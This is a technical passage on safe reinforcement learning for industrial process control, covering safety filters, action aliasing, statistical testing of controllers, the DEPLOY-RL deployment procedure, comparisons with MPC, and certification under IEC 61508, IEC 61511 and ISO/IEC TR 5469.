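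At 9 °C, the reactor's safe actions run from 0.9 to 2. If the policy outputs 0.2, *replacement* applies either a random safe action or the fallback's action, which is 2. *Projection* applies the closest safe action, 0.9. *Masking* restricts the policy to safe actions. With five valve positions, it removes −2, −1 and 0 and scales up the probabilities of the other two. For a continuous valve, it can map the full range, −2 to 2, onto the safe range, which turns 0.2 into about 1.5. The formula that Krasowski and colleagues tested requires both ranges to have the same centre, so it wouldn't work for the reactor at 9 °C.

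Without a disturbance, projection leaves the reactor at 9 °C, while the fallback brings it down to 7.9 °C, where the range of safe actions is about twice as wide. Krasowski and colleagues found in their experiments that very few safe actions remained after a few projections in a row.

They compared the three filters, all using the same invariant set, on a pendulum and on a simulated quadrotor that moves in a vertical plane and has six state variables. The tests covered TD3, SAC, DQN (an algorithm for discrete actions) and two versions of PPO, with ten seeds each. The table shows mean quadrotor results for two of the algorithms over 30 test episodes, with no penalty for triggering the filter. Rewards closer to zero are better.

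| Method | PPO: reward | PPO: steps changed | TD3: reward | TD3: steps changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | −0.86 | – | −0.90 | – |
| Replacement, random | −0.39 | 23% | −0.19 | 12% |
| Replacement, fallback | −0.27 | 27% | −0.26 | 5% |
| Projection | −0.31 | 47% | −0.25 | 26% |
| Masking | −0.43 | – | −0.16 | – |

No filtered policy violated a limit. This mostly confirms that the programs were correct, because the simulated disturbances never left the range that the filters assumed. The unfiltered policies in the table had violation rates of 94% and 95%, but they had also failed to learn the task. Unfiltered PPO with discrete actions had no violations in its test episodes, and its reward of −0.11 equalled the best filtered result for that algorithm.

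Replacement performed best on average across the five algorithms, and Krasowski and colleagues found it the easiest to build for continuous actions. They advise against projection unless a barrier function or an MPC formulation already exists, because small rounding errors sometimes prevented the optimiser from finding a solution. Masking was the best filter for TD3 but the worst for PPO, and the comparison covered only two simulated tasks, so it is weak evidence for any general ranking.

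The industrial evidence in their survey includes work with ABB on multi-energy systems by Ceusters and colleagues (2023), who compared replacing unsafe actions with a fallback and replacing them with a random safe action. Both methods started out better than unfiltered RL, and the fallback did better than the random safe action.

When the filter changes an action during training, for example from 0.2 to 0.9, the learning algorithm can record either the action the policy proposed or the one the filter applied. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* recommends recording the applied action. In the benchmark, this helped projection but harmed replacement, especially with PPO, which is designed to learn from data generated by its own current policy. With random replacement and continuous PPO, the filter still changed 86% of steps after such training, compared with 10% when the algorithm recorded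 the proposed action and subtracted a penalty for each intervention. The penalty method also achieved a better reward.

### Action aliasing

Penalties help because projection can turn different proposals into the same action, so the learning algorithm can't distinguish them by reward. At 9 °C, proposals of −2, 0 and 0.2 all become 0.9 and earn the same reward. *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection* (Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues, 2025) calls this *action aliasing*. Under the reward −x², the best action at 9 °C is 2, but raising a proposal from 0.2 to 0.3 doesn't change the reward, so the policy gets no signal to move towards 2.

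How much harm filtering does depends on where the filter is placed during training, because the placement changes how the policy learns. The safety guarantee is the same in both arrangements because the filter applies the same correction.

If the filter sits in the environment, the algorithm treats it as part of the plant. The critic estimates the value of the proposed action, and the true value is the same for every proposal below 0.9, so a perfect critic would give the policy no gradient there. A trained critic is a smooth approximation that rounds off the corner at 0.9, and this error can by chance move the policy in the right direction.

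If the filter is part of the policy, it forms the network's last layer, and the critic evaluates only the action that reaches the valve. The critic can learn that 1.0 is better than 0.9, but the update has to pass back through the filter. Because the filter's output stays at 0.9 when the proposal moves from 0.2 to 0.3, its slope there is exactly zero, however accurate the critic is. On a plant with several valves, the update loses only the component perpendicular to the boundary of the safe set.

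Markgraf and colleagues prove that the best achievable return is the same in both arrangements. Each training step is also identical for A2C, an actor-critic algorithm whose policy samples actions from a probability distribution and whose critic rates states instead of actions. The two arrangements differ for algorithms such as TD3, whose policy outputs a single action.

With the filter in the environment, the usual remedy is to subtract w(u − u_safe)² from the reward, where u_safe is the action the filter applied. With w = 1 and u_safe = 0.9, the penalty is 0.49 for a proposal of 0.2 and 0.36 for a proposal of 0.3, so the reward again rises as the proposal approaches the safe action. With the filter in the policy, a reward penalty can't remove the zero slope. The engineer can instead include the squared distance between u and u_safe as a penalty in the policy's own training objective, or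 train a second critic to predict future penalties, as the paper proposes.

The table gives mean returns for TD3 over seven training runs. Values closer to zero are better. The columns with a remedy show results for the best of four penalty weights, which makes the remedies look better than they are.

| Task | In environment | In policy | In environment, penalty | In policy, best remedy | Training time, policy ÷ environment |
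|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | −11.5 | −10.5 | −13.2 | −7.5 | 6 |
| Quadrotor | −49.4 | −66.3 | −42.8 | −44.3 | 12 |
| Navigation | −34.2 | −51.3 | −32.7 | −26.1 | 4 |
| Battery and heat pump | −16.1 | −26.5 | −18.7 | −12.6 | 12 |

The filter in the environment did better on three of the four tasks when no remedy was used. With a remedy, the filter in the policy did better on three, but training took about 4 to 12 times as long. For most plants it makes sense to start with the filter in the environment, which also leaves the learning algorithm unchanged.

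A policy trained this way may depend heavily on its filter. On the quadrotor, the filter in the environment still corrected the trained TD3 policy an average of 194 times per episode, or 46 times with the strongest penalty. Removing the filter after training removes the guarantee and leaves a policy that has never had to keep the plant safe by itself.

### Objections to filters

The most common objection to a filter is that it needs a model, which RL was supposed to make unnecessary. This is largely true, but a model for safety can be much cruder than a model for good performance. Suppose an engineer knows only that the reactor's growth factor is at most 1.15 and that the disturbance is at most 1.2. The invariant set shrinks to (2 − 1.2)/0.15 = 5.3 °C, and the filter starts to act at about 1.9 °C. If the true growth factor is between 1.05 and 1.15, the policy u = 1.1x keeps the reactor within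 1.3 °C of its setpoint, so the filter never changes the policy's actions.

If the model is too crude, the filter leaves the policy almost no choice. With a growth factor anywhere between 1.1 and 1.3 and a disturbance of up to 1.5, the set shrinks to 1.7 °C, and even at the setpoint the filter would allow only actions between about −0.17 and 0.17. Engineers can check a crude model against plant records to confirm that it covers the plant's past behavior, but that doesn't show it will cover future behavior.

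A filter may also find no safe action. With an exact invariant set, this can't happen as long as the plant starts inside the set and the assumptions hold. If the assumptions fail and the reactor gets hotter than 10 °C, the condition requires more cooling than the valve can give. The filter then needs a rule for this case, such as applying full cooling and relying on the interlock for any further protection. Separate filters for separate limits can cause the same problem. If the temperature filter requires u to be at least 0.9 and a filter for the jacket pressure requires at most 0.5, no action satisfies both, even though each filter has a safe action on its own. To prevent this, the engineer has to compute one invariant set for all the limits together.

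Filters vary widely in how much computation they need. The reactor's filter needs one multiplication. Krasowski and colleagues report that Hamilton–Jacobi reachability, an exact method for computing invariant sets, becomes impractical above about four state variables. Methods that approximate the sets with simpler shapes scale much better but certify smaller sets. Most of this computation happens before the controller starts. The main exception is predictive filters, which optimise while the controller runs and use a stored plan if the optimiser is late.

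When a filtered policy is too cautious, the penalty for triggering the filter is often more to blame than the filter itself. In the battery and heat-pump task, the policy had to keep a house between 18 and 24 °C while buying electricity cheaply. Every penalty weight that Markgraf and colleagues tried with the filter in the environment made the return worse. At w = 1 the policy never triggered the filter, but its return fell from −16.1 to −23.1 because it had learned to stay far from limits that the filter would have enforced anyway. A low intervention rate is therefore not evidence of a good policy, and an engineer tuning the penalty should also monitor the plant's performance.

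## Testing and comparing finished controllers

A safety filter's proof does not cover programming errors, sticking valves or late sensor readings, and a policy without a filter often has no proof. Engineers therefore have to test the finished controller, and what they can claim afterwards depends on how they chose the tests and how many they ran.

### Choosing the tests

Nominal runs reproduce the plant's normal operating conditions. For the reactor, each run would start near the setpoint, with w drawn at random between −1 and 1. Such runs measure performance but seldom reach dangerous states. The faulty two-unit policy described earlier, which gives too little cooling near 10 °C, would pass all of them.

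Stress scenarios change the conditions on purpose. An engineer could hold w at +1 for an hour, delay each reading by a minute, let the sensor drift or weaken the valve. The assumptions behind a guarantee are a good source of such scenarios. If a guarantee fails while its assumptions hold, there is an error in the proof or the program. Runs that slightly break the assumptions show how much margin the controller has left.

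In a search for failures, a program uses the results so far to choose the next scenario. On the reactor, it could vary the starting temperature and the disturbance. It would find the faulty policy's failure as soon as it tried a start above 8.5 °C with w held at +1, because from there the temperature keeps rising until it crosses the limit. The share of failed runs can't be used as a failure rate, since the program concentrates on conditions where failure is likely.

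For the final estimate, the engineer draws new scenarios with the same frequencies as in operation, and uses none of them for training or tuning. *Zero-failure testing of binary classifiers* (2024) considers systems that developers have already calibrated with the aim of passing the test. In *Comfort as a Constraint or as a Cost in Reinforcement Learning*, Liebeskind, Bhend and colleagues (2026) ran 128 tuning trials for each of 28 learner variants, about 3,600 in all, on a simulated heat pump. To keep lucky tuning scores out of the results, they fixed ten two-week episodes in advance, tuned on five and reported results only from the other five.

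### What a clean run proves

If a controller fails at a constant rate of λ per hour, regardless of its history, the chance of no failure in n hours is e^(−λn). This chance falls to 5% when λ = 3.0/n, so n hours without a failure give a 95% upper bound of about 3/n on the failure rate. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

| Operation without a failure | 95% upper bound on failures per hour |
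|---|---|
| 840 hours | 3.6 × 10⁻³ |
| 4 years | 8.6 × 10⁻⁵ |
| 34 years | 10⁻⁵ |
| 342 years | 10⁻⁶ |

The first two durations come from the real operating records described in the section on commissioning. Neither is long enough to show that a controller meets even SIL 1, which allows at most 10⁻⁵ dangerous failures per hour. A single failure raises the bound to about 4.7/n, which increases the operating time needed from 34 years to 54.

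*Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020), on autonomous vehicles, explains that 95% confidence means a test would have at most a 5% chance of showing no failures if the true failure rate were above the bound. It does not mean there is a 95% probability that the rate is below the bound, because that probability also depends on what the engineer had reason to believe before the test.

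Conservative Bayesian inference, the method used in that paper, takes such prior evidence into account. The engineer states only a partial belief, and the method uses the least favourable probability distribution consistent with it. Suppose earlier evidence makes the engineer 80% confident that the failure rate is at most 10⁻⁶ per hour. In the least favourable case, the rate is exactly 10⁻⁶ with probability 80% and just above 10⁻⁵ with probability 20%. Reaching 95% confidence that the rate is at most 10⁻⁵ then takes about 20 years without a failure instead of 34. The prior evidence has to be strong to help, and the test is still long.

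For safety functions that act on demand, assessors count test demands instead of hours. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022) gives the example of the protection system at Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station. An assessor needs between 10,000 and 100,000 test demands to be 99% confident that the system fails at most once in 10,000 demands. The formula gives about 46,000 test demands, all without a failure.

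### When the rule of three does not apply

The rule of three assumes that conditions do not change. Suppose a policy never fails on ordinary feed but fails on average once per 100 hours of warm feed, and the feed is warm 1% of the time. The overall failure rate is 10⁻⁴ per hour, and the policy has a 92% chance of running for 840 hours without a failure. If the plant then switches to a supplier whose feed is always warm, the rate rises to 10⁻² per hour, almost three times the bound from the clean run. The bound also no longer applies if the policy is retrained or the catalyst is replaced, because the test data came from a different system.

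The rule also assumes that the hours are independent, but hours within the same long warm batch are not. The paper with the Sizewell example gives a theorem for checking how far doubts about independence weaken the confidence.

A test of a supervised controller measures the controller and its supervisor together. *Scan the Skill, Govern the Action* (2026) discusses software agents whose actions a person approves. If the reviewer catches the bad actions, a clean record is evidence about the reviewer, and the paper identifies no way to recover the agent's own failure rate from that record. The same applies to a reactor policy tested with an attentive operator or a safety filter, so its clean hours remain useful only if the operator or filter stays in place.

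A neural network controller needs little computing time to run for many simulated hours. Liebeskind and colleagues measured 22 microseconds for their network to choose an action and about 4.3 seconds for an MPC controller with hard comfort limits. At one action every 15 minutes, 300,000 hours of operation would take 26 seconds of computing for the network and 60 days for the MPC, not counting the time to run the simulator. As with the backoff tests, the resulting bound of 10⁻⁵ per hour would hold only for the simulator.

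### DEPLOY-RL and the decision to deploy

*DEPLOY-RL* (Jang, Baek and colleagues, IJCAI 2026) gives operators a procedure for deciding from test results whether to use a newly trained policy. The procedure deploys the policy, rejects it or abstains. If it abstains, a conventional PID or MPC controller runs the plant.

The study ran its tests on two simulated plants. One is a proprietary model of a papermaking line with 18 sensors and three actuators. Each run lasts eight hours, during which the paper's weight must stay within 2% of its target and its moisture within 1.5%. The other is the Tennessee Eastman process, which Downs and Vogel published in 1993 as a challenge problem for plant-wide control. It links a reactor to a condenser, a separator and a stripper, with a recycle stream that carries any upset back to the reactor. The version in the study has 52 measured variables, 12 manipulated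 ones and 21 standard disturbances, and each run lasts 48 hours.

The scenarios come from a stated mix of 70% nominal and 30% stress conditions. On the papermaking line, the stresses are sensor noise, delay and drift. On the chemical plant, they are the standard disturbances combined with noise and sticking valves. Each run receives the score

f = 1 − (0.5v + 0.3c + 0.2t),

where v is the violation rate, c is a tail-risk term (the CVaR of the worst 5%) and t is the recovery time as a fraction of the run. A run fails if f is below 0.8, and a policy counts as unsafe if more than 5% of its runs fail.

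The procedure for a new policy has four steps:

1. A search runs the policy in chosen scenarios. It favours those where the predicted score is close to 0.8, where the prediction is uncertain, and which are likely under the stated mix.
2. A small neural network, the certifier, turns a summary of the search into a predicted risk p between 0 and 1.
3. The program adds a safety margin q to p.
4. It deploys the policy if p + q is at most 0.05, rejects it if p alone is above 0.05, and otherwise abstains.

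*Conformal calibration* uses the certifier's past errors to set the margin for error in its next prediction. Jang and colleagues trained 500 further policies and labelled each safe or unsafe based on scenarios that the search had not used. The certifier's error is 0 for a safe policy and 1 − p for an unsafe one, so it is large when the certifier failed to detect a danger. The margin q is the 451st smallest of the 500 errors.

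Suppose 150 of the 500 policies are unsafe, and the certifier gave 110 of them a risk of 0.97 and the other 40 a risk below 0.9. Sorted from smallest to largest, the errors are 350 zeros, 110 values of 0.03 and 40 values above 0.1, so q = 0.03. The rule deploys a new policy with p = 0.01, abstains on one with p = 0.03 and rejects one with p = 0.2. If the certifier had given 60 unsafe policies a risk below 0.9 instead of 40, q would be above 0.1 and the rule would never deploy a policy.

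### The scores, and how to read them

The table averages the results over both plants. The unsafe-deployment rate is the paper's "false-go" rate, and coverage is the share of policies that received a definite decision.

| Method | Approach | Unsafe-deployment rate | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| PID | deterministic | 22.3% | 94.1% |
| MPC | deterministic | 18.7% | 93.2% |
| Robust MPC | deterministic | 11.2% | 71.4% |
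| PPO | standard RL | 29.4% | 97.2% |
| PPO-Lagrangian | constrained RL | 14.2% | 91.6% |
| CPO | constrained RL | 12.8% | 89.4% |
| Recovery RL | constrained RL | 10.6% | 85.2% |
| DEPLOY-RL | decision procedure | 4.4% | 88.6% |

Constrained RL did clearly better than standard RL here, with less than half of PPO's rate. It also did better than PID and ordinary MPC, and about as well as robust MPC, with higher coverage. Deterministic control was therefore not always the safest by this score on these two simulators.

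The other methods produce controllers, while DEPLOY-RL, in the last row, decides whether to use one and may decline. Without the option to abstain, its rate rose to 16.4%, worse than that of any constrained method. A fairer comparison is with other decision procedures, the best of which had a rate of 8.6% and a coverage of 79.8%. DEPLOY-RL also needed fewer simulated runs per policy, at 152, compared with 320 for that procedure and 185 for a standard boundary search. Its average rate of 4.4% combines 3.7% for papermaking and 5.1% for Tennessee Eastman.

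A "safe" policy in this study can still break its limits often. A run with a violation rate of 20% (v = 0.2) passes if c = 0.2 and t = 0.1, because its score is 0.82. Up to 5% of runs may also fail outright. If each failed run were one dangerous failure, the failure rate would be 6 × 10⁻³ per hour on the papermaking line and 10⁻³ per hour on the chemical plant, roughly 600 and 100 times the upper limit of SIL 1. The weights in the score are a matter of judgement, and changing them by 20% moved the unsafe-deployment rate by about 1.2 percentage points.

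The theorem behind the procedure is correct, but it guarantees only that the probability of a new policy being *both* unsafe and deployed is at most 10%. The paper also describes its metric as the share of *deployed* policies that fail, which can be much higher than 10%. Out of 1,000 new policies, the theorem allows an average of 100 unsafe deployments. If the procedure deploys 500 of the 1,000, 20% of the deployed policies could be unsafe. Coverage does not show this share, because it counts rejections as well as deployments.

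The theorem also requires the new policy to be exchangeable with the 500 calibration policies, meaning that shuffling all 501 would not change the probabilities. Jang and colleagues made their pool from 18 combinations of training settings and 28 random seeds, which they call a practical approximation. An engineer would break the assumption by training 20 policies and submitting the one with the highest reward, or by using a new algorithm.

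The 10% bound can also fail when conditions change. The unsafe-deployment rate rose to 7.2% when the real mix of scenarios differed from the stated one by 10%. With a 30% difference, it reached 19.4%, or 9.2% if the program kept recalibrating. The rate was 12% to 15% when the procedure was used on a plant other than the one it was trained for. Jang and colleagues say that the guarantee is relative to the simulator. They recommend checking the simulator against the plant and first running the policy in shadow mode, where it proposes actions but does not control anything.

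### How robust MPC can fail the test while its theorem holds

Robust MPC has an unsafe-deployment rate of 11.2% in the table despite its safety proof. Brunke and colleagues describe the guarantee as covering only disturbances inside the assumed bound. The delay, drift and sticking valves in the stress scenarios may lie outside that bound.

On the reactor, the tube extends 2.5 °C on each side of the plan if readings arrive without delay. A one-minute delay widens this to more than 3.8 °C on each side. The correction can then require 1.9 units of cooling, but the design reserved only 1.25. The theorem assumes no delay, so it does not apply in this case.

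How engineers build the controller also matters. The fallback in the study is a robust MPC with limits 15% tighter than the real ones. On the reactor, the margin would be 2.25 °C, slightly less than the tube requires. A round percentage is a reasonable engineering choice, but the theorem applies only if the margin covers the worst case.

A controller can also fail on the score without breaking any limit. Suppose recovery means returning to within 2 °C of the setpoint. Under a steady disturbance of +1, the rule u = 0.5x holds the reactor 2.5 °C above the setpoint indefinitely, so t = 1 and the score is at most 0.8. Any tail risk then makes the run a failure, although the temperature never came near 15 °C.

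### One house, three approaches

Liebeskind and colleagues offer a cleaner comparison, because every controller controlled the same simulated house in the same weather. A heat pump has to keep the temperature within comfort limits, which are tighter when people are at home, while using little electricity. The table shows averages over the three held-out episodes outside the summer. One kelvin-hour (K h) is one degree outside the limits for one hour.

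| Controller | Penalty on violations | Energy, kWh/m² | Violation, K h |
|---|---|---|---|
| PI | none | 2.50 | 59.1 |
| MPC | fixed, 2 | 2.16 | 6.5 |
| MPC, hard limits | fixed, 1,000 | 2.30 | 4.3 |
| SAC | fixed, 2 | 2.11 | 13.1 |
| SAC | fixed, 100 | 3.10 | 3.8 |
| SAC-Lagrangian | learned, at most 100 | 2.81 | 7.5 |

MPC with hard limits had less than a tenth of the PI controller's violation and used 8% less energy. Part of this gap arose because the MPC had more information. The PI controller had no advance information about when the limits would tighten, and half of its violation occurred in the two hours after a change. The MPC received exact forecasts of the weather and the occupants' heat output, which no real controller would have.

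Constrained RL showed no clear advantage over a well-chosen fixed penalty. SAC with a penalty of 100 had half the violation of SAC-Lagrangian and used 10% more energy. With DDPG as the base algorithm, the fixed penalty cut the violation from 12.7 to 5.2 K h and used 2.5% more energy, a difference within the variation between seeds. This is because no policy could meet the violation budget of zero, since some runs start outside the limits and the house has no cooling. The learned penalty therefore rose to its cap of 100 in all ten training runs, so the constrained learners were in effect trained with a fixed penalty.

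The hard-limit MPC violated its limits for the same reason. It treats them as soft constraints, with a penalty so large that it stays within them whenever its model predicts that it can.

At a penalty of 2, energy use differed by at most 2% among the three algorithms, while switching to hard limits changed it by 7% for MPC and about 30% for RL. A comparison that gives MPC a hard limit and RL a mild penalty therefore mostly measures the difference in penalties. The study covers one house in one climate, and its held-out results come from 42 days, far too few to reveal a rare failure.

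Constrained RL did better in robot simulations. In *PPO-EAL*, Ding, Gao and colleagues (2026) trained PPO and several constrained versions with identical networks. On a four-legged robot, PPO exceeded a joint-position limit in 8.3% of samples and PPO-Lagrangian in 0.8%, with almost the same reward (27.2 and 27.1). On a robot arm, the rate of exceeding the gripper's speed limit fell from 2.9% to 0.05%, again without reducing the reward. The budgets here were achievable, for example 1% of samples for the joint positions, which may explain the difference from the house results. The results also depended on the seed. Without an extra term to steady the penalty, the paper's own method exceeded its torque budget in several of five training runs.

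### Comparisons on hardware

Side-by-side tests on real equipment are rare. Mulayim, Pergantis and colleagues (2025), in *Comparative Field Deployment of Model-Based Reinforcement Learning and Model Predictive Control*, ran MPC and RL for about a month each in an occupied house in Indiana. Both controllers chose the thermostat's setpoint, and the heat pump's own control system did the rest. The RL controller learned a model of the house from past data and updated it every day. It had no separate safety constraint, and the study did not include constrained RL.

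| | Constant setpoint | MPC | RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Energy saved, adjusted for outdoor temperature | – | 18.1% (4.4 to 30.9) | 20.9% (2.6 to 38.4) |
| Energy saved, adjusted for indoor temperature too | – | 11.3% (7.3 to 15.2) | 8.0% (4.1 to 11.9) |
| Average indoor temperature | 19.9 °C | 19.1 °C | 18.3 °C |
| Occupants predicted to be dissatisfied | 7.3% | 9.9% | 13.5% |

The brackets show 95% confidence intervals. The estimated savings in the first row are larger for RL, but RL also kept the house cooler. After adjusting for that, the estimated savings are larger for MPC. Neither difference between MPC and RL is statistically significant. The occupants reported discomfort three times under RL. The first report came on the second day, when the controller let the house get cold before it adapted.

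Mulayim and colleagues estimate that RL would need about two days of control work in another house and MPC about five, on top of four days of installation for either. That saving is a real advantage for RL where a mistake means only a cold morning. During online learning, however, the learned model came to treat sunshine as a cooling effect, an error that energy bills would not reveal. The two controllers ran in different winters, with 23 usable days each. Even 23 days without a failure would only bound the failure rate at 5.4 × 10⁻³ per hour.

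Hardware tests can also reveal failures in deterministic controllers. *Cooptimizing Safety and Performance Using Safety Value-Constrained Model Predictive Control* (2026) compared three controllers on a real robot arm that had to reach a goal without hitting an obstacle. Ordinary MPC was safe in 30% of runs, a safety filter in 40%, and MPC with an added constraint on a safety value, which scores how safe each state is, in 80%. A filter with an exact invariant set, a correct model and a valid disturbance bound would have prevented every violation, so at least one of those conditions did not hold on the arm. The percentages also mean little without the number of runs. If there were ten per controller, eight safe runs would be compatible with a true rate from 44% to 97%.

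## Getting the controller through a safety assessment

Tests like these measure how well a controller behaves overall. A safety assessor certifies only that a stated safety function will work when needed, to a stated SIL, and that its developers followed a controlled process. For the reactor, the function might be to apply full cooling through a separate valve when a separate thermometer reads at least 5.8 °C above the setpoint, failing on at most two demands in a hundred. This specification does not include the controller's energy use, product quality or average temperature.

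The process matters because software fails differently from hardware. A valve sticks at random, so engineers can estimate a failure rate from records of similar valves. IEC 61508 calls a failure caused by a design error a systematic failure. *Artificial intelligence* (ISO/IEC TR 5469, 2024) repeats the standard's definition of a systematic failure as one with a definite cause, which only a change to the design, the manufacturing process, the procedures or the documents can remove. A frozen policy that mishandles warm feed has this kind of fault. For software, IEC 61508 therefore mainly requires evidence that the developers worked in a way that avoids design errors and finds the remaining ones.

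### From hazard analysis to certificate

The usual sequence has four steps. The account of IEC 61511 here is based on a podcast by Ed Marszal's consultancy, Kenexis, in which he goes through the standard clause by clause. Marszal has been a member of the American committee for the standard since 1994.

1. *Hazard analysis.* A team describes each hazardous event, its causes, its likelihood and its consequences, in start-up, shutdown and maintenance as well as normal running. Since 2016 the standard has also required a security risk assessment. For a learned controller, start-up and maintenance deserve extra attention because training often leaves them out, and the security assessment should cover someone replacing the file of network weights.
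2. *Allocation.* The team decides how much of the necessary risk reduction each layer of protection must provide. This step gives the safety function its SIL.
3. *Design evidence.* The developers show that the function meets its requirements. The contents list of IEC's 2025 draft of the software part of IEC 61508 includes a requirements specification, a validation plan, architecture, module and integration testing, control of modifications and confidence in software tools.
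4. *Independent assessment.* People outside the project check the record. Gofore's *Understanding IEC 61508* (2025), an article from a consultancy, notes that organisations such as the TÜVs, the German inspection bodies, often assess components that manufacturers want to reuse in several industries.

An ordinary PID loop or MPC controller goes through the first two steps but usually not the last two. IEC 61511 does not require engineers to design the basic control system to its rules, because the SIS acts when basic control fails. The same applies to a learned controller used for basic control, whether it was trained with standard or constrained RL. The hazard analysis still has to cover how often the controller fails and what happens when it does.

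### The credit for ordinary control

IEC 61511 limits what a plant may claim for a control system that was not designed to a SIL. The figures come from the 2016 edition, which is still current. The set of standards that IEC (2026) published in February contains the 2016 edition of Part 1 with its 2017 amendment.

The first restriction applies to control failures as a cause of accidents. The hazard analysis may not assume that basic control fails dangerously less often than 10⁻⁵ times per hour, or about once in 11 years, which most companies round to once in ten years. The 10⁻⁵ limit is also the upper end of the SIL 1 range for a continuous function, so anyone who claims a lower rate is claiming that the controller meets SIL 1 and has to develop it to that standard.

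Marszal considers the figure pessimistic for hardware, since it implies ten dangerous failures a year in a small plant with 100 loops. He defends it because it also has to cover human error. Plants often change control loops without a formal review, and an operator can leave a loop in manual mode.

The second restriction limits how much risk reduction a plant may claim from protective functions in its control system. In Kenexis's episode on protection layers, Marszal explains that each function may reduce the risk by a factor of at most 10. The plant may claim one such function if a control failure started the accident, and two if something else did.

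His example is a fired heater, in which a burner heats liquid flowing through tubes. If the flow drops, the tubes can overheat and burst. Many control systems respond by turning the burner down to a minimum flame, which protects the tubes without a full shutdown. If a failed pump caused the low flow, the plant may count both this response and an operator's reaction to a high-temperature alarm as protection. If the flow controller caused it, the plant may count only one, and the burner response probably doesn't qualify because it uses the same flow sensor as the failed controller.

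The functions also have to be independent enough to justify the credit. Marszal recommends separate sensors, input cards, output cards and valves. His fault-tree calculations show that two functions that share only a processor can reach a combined factor of 100 but not 1,000. A backup processor does not make them independent, because it takes over only if the system detects the first processor's failure. If both processors run the same policy, they also share its design errors.

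Under these rules, a safety filter can receive less credit than its proof might suggest. With a correct model, the reactor's filter prevents every violation the policy could cause. But if it runs in the ordinary control computer, the plant can claim a factor of at most 10 for it, because the processor, program and thermometer can all fail. If the policy and the filter use the same thermometer, the filter earns no credit against a fault in that thermometer. To claim more, the plant would have to move the filter into the SIS, with its own thermometer, processor and valve. The filter's software would be easy to assess there, because it consists of one multiplication and two comparisons.

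### A learned controller outside the safety function

Keeping the learned controller out of the safety function avoids most of the design evidence, but its failures still place demands on the trip. Suppose the company tolerates one runaway in 50,000 years, and the relief valve fails once in a hundred demands. An operator earns no credit here, because a fault that closes the cooling valve leaves too little time. If control fails dangerously f times a year, the trip may fail on at most

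2 × 10⁻⁵/(0.01f)

of its demands.

| Dangerous control failures per year | Permitted failures of the trip per demand | Trip required |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.2 | below SIL 1 |
| 0.1 | 0.02 | SIL 1 |
| 1 | 0.002 | SIL 2 |

The middle row is the usual assumption for an ordinary control loop. A learned controller that fails once a year needs a SIL 2 trip, so the trip may use up the money saved on certifying the controller. The failure rate in the first row almost removes the need for a trip, but the plant may claim that rate (0.01 a year, or 1.1 × 10⁻⁶ per hour) only if the controller itself meets SIL 1.

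Even the middle row's figure of one failure in ten years needs a justification, because it reflects long experience with ordinary loops and nobody has comparable experience with a new policy. By the rule of three, demonstrating that rate with 95% confidence would take 30 years of operation without a failure. The standard's limit only stops the team from assuming a rate that is too low, so it doesn't justify using this one.

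Restricting the policy's authority avoids the problem. Suppose the rule u = 0.5(x − r) controls the valve, and the policy only chooses the setpoint r, which ordinary code keeps within 1.5 °C of normal. If the thermometers are accurate to 0.5 °C, the deviation stays within

(0.5 × 1.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 + 1)/0.4 = 5 °C,

and the trip's thermometer never reads more than 5.5 °C above the setpoint. Even the worst policy cannot cause a demand on the trip while the disturbance stays within its bound. The team can then use the figure for an ordinary loop, because only a failure of that loop, or of the code that restricts r, can reach the trip. The cost is a narrower band than the 3 °C used earlier, which may leave the policy less room to improve production.

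### A learned controller inside the safety function

If the learned controller is itself the safety function, it needs the full design evidence, and the three approaches start from very different positions.

An interlock or a proportional rule takes a few lines of code. A reviewer can trace each line to a requirement, and a calculation such as the one above can serve as part of the verification. Robust MPC is harder to assess because its optimiser may contain thousands of lines and take a variable time to finish. If the optimiser is late, the controller uses the stored plan from the previous step. The plant must also satisfy the theorem's assumptions. For example, if the tube assumes that the valve delivers full cooling, someone has to test that it does.

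With standard RL, the developers write a reward, and the training program produces the controller. No weight in the network corresponds to the requirement to stay below 15 °C, so an assessor can't check that requirement by reviewing the controller line by line. The assessor would have to examine the training program and the simulator, because they act as tools that produce safety software.

Constrained RL has the same difficulty, and its budget for average cost is not the rate of dangerous failures that an assessor needs.

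An assessor has more reason to accept a verified network, because its proof covers every state in a stated range. Engineers can sometimes replace the network with traditional software that does what the model learned, an option TR 5469 mentions. The two-unit policy verified earlier is u = 0.8x, with x limited to the range from −4 to 4 °C. An engineer could write that as one line of ordinary code, although few trained policies are as simple.

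### TR 5469 and its classes

TR 5469 describes how functional safety engineers might treat AI, but it does not set requirements. The Bureau of Indian Standards has adopted its text unchanged as *Artificial Intelligence* (2024). According to the report, mature safety standards did not cover AI, and some forbade it. The report classifies applications by technology class and usage level.

Class I covers technology that developers can build and review under existing safety standards. Class II needs additional methods, such as further verification, to reach the necessary risk reduction. When the report appeared, no known set of methods was sufficient for class III. One controller can contain several classes. The software libraries that run a neural network may be class I, while the trained model is more likely to be class II or III.

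The usage level describes the job that the AI does. The reactor examples in the table are illustrations.

| Level | Use of AI | Example on the reactor |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | In the safety system, able to make decisions automatically | A policy operates the trip |
| A2 | In the safety system, without automatic decisions | A network checks the trip's thermometer for drift |
| B1 | Only in development, for a function that can make automatic decisions | RL selects the trip's threshold |
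| B2 | Only in development, without automatic decisions | A network suggests test scenarios |
| C | Outside the safety function, with an indirect effect on it | A policy controls the cooling valve |
| D | Outside the safety function, with no effect on it | A policy predicts when to order feed |

Level C explicitly includes AI that changes the number of demands on a safety system, as most learned process controllers do. The scheme is stricter than it first appears, because a class III policy has no accepted set of methods at level C either, even though IEC 61511 would let it run as ordinary control.

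An engineer can either produce enough evidence to move the policy into class II, for example by verifying the network, or reach level D, where existing safety concepts are enough for every class. Level D requires the AI to be segregated and its behaviour controlled well enough that it cannot affect the safety function. The narrow setpoint band is a good argument for level D, because the policy cannot choose a setpoint that reaches the trip point. Level D is also the only level at which the scheme allows learning to continue during operation.

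TR 5469 also covers functions without AI that keep AI-controlled equipment safe. It describes a conventional backup controller that takes over when a monitor detects danger, and a supervisor that restricts the AI to safe actions. According to TR 5469, an architecture that tolerates failures is preferable to one that depends only on better AI, but simple limits can be so tight that the AI merely imitates the limiter. It also states that a limit based only on the current input usually doesn't suit a plant that responds slowly, and recommends control theory methods that find an invariant set. On the reactor, a filter with a limit of 10 °C follows this advice, unlike an output limit that only keeps the next reading below 15 °C.

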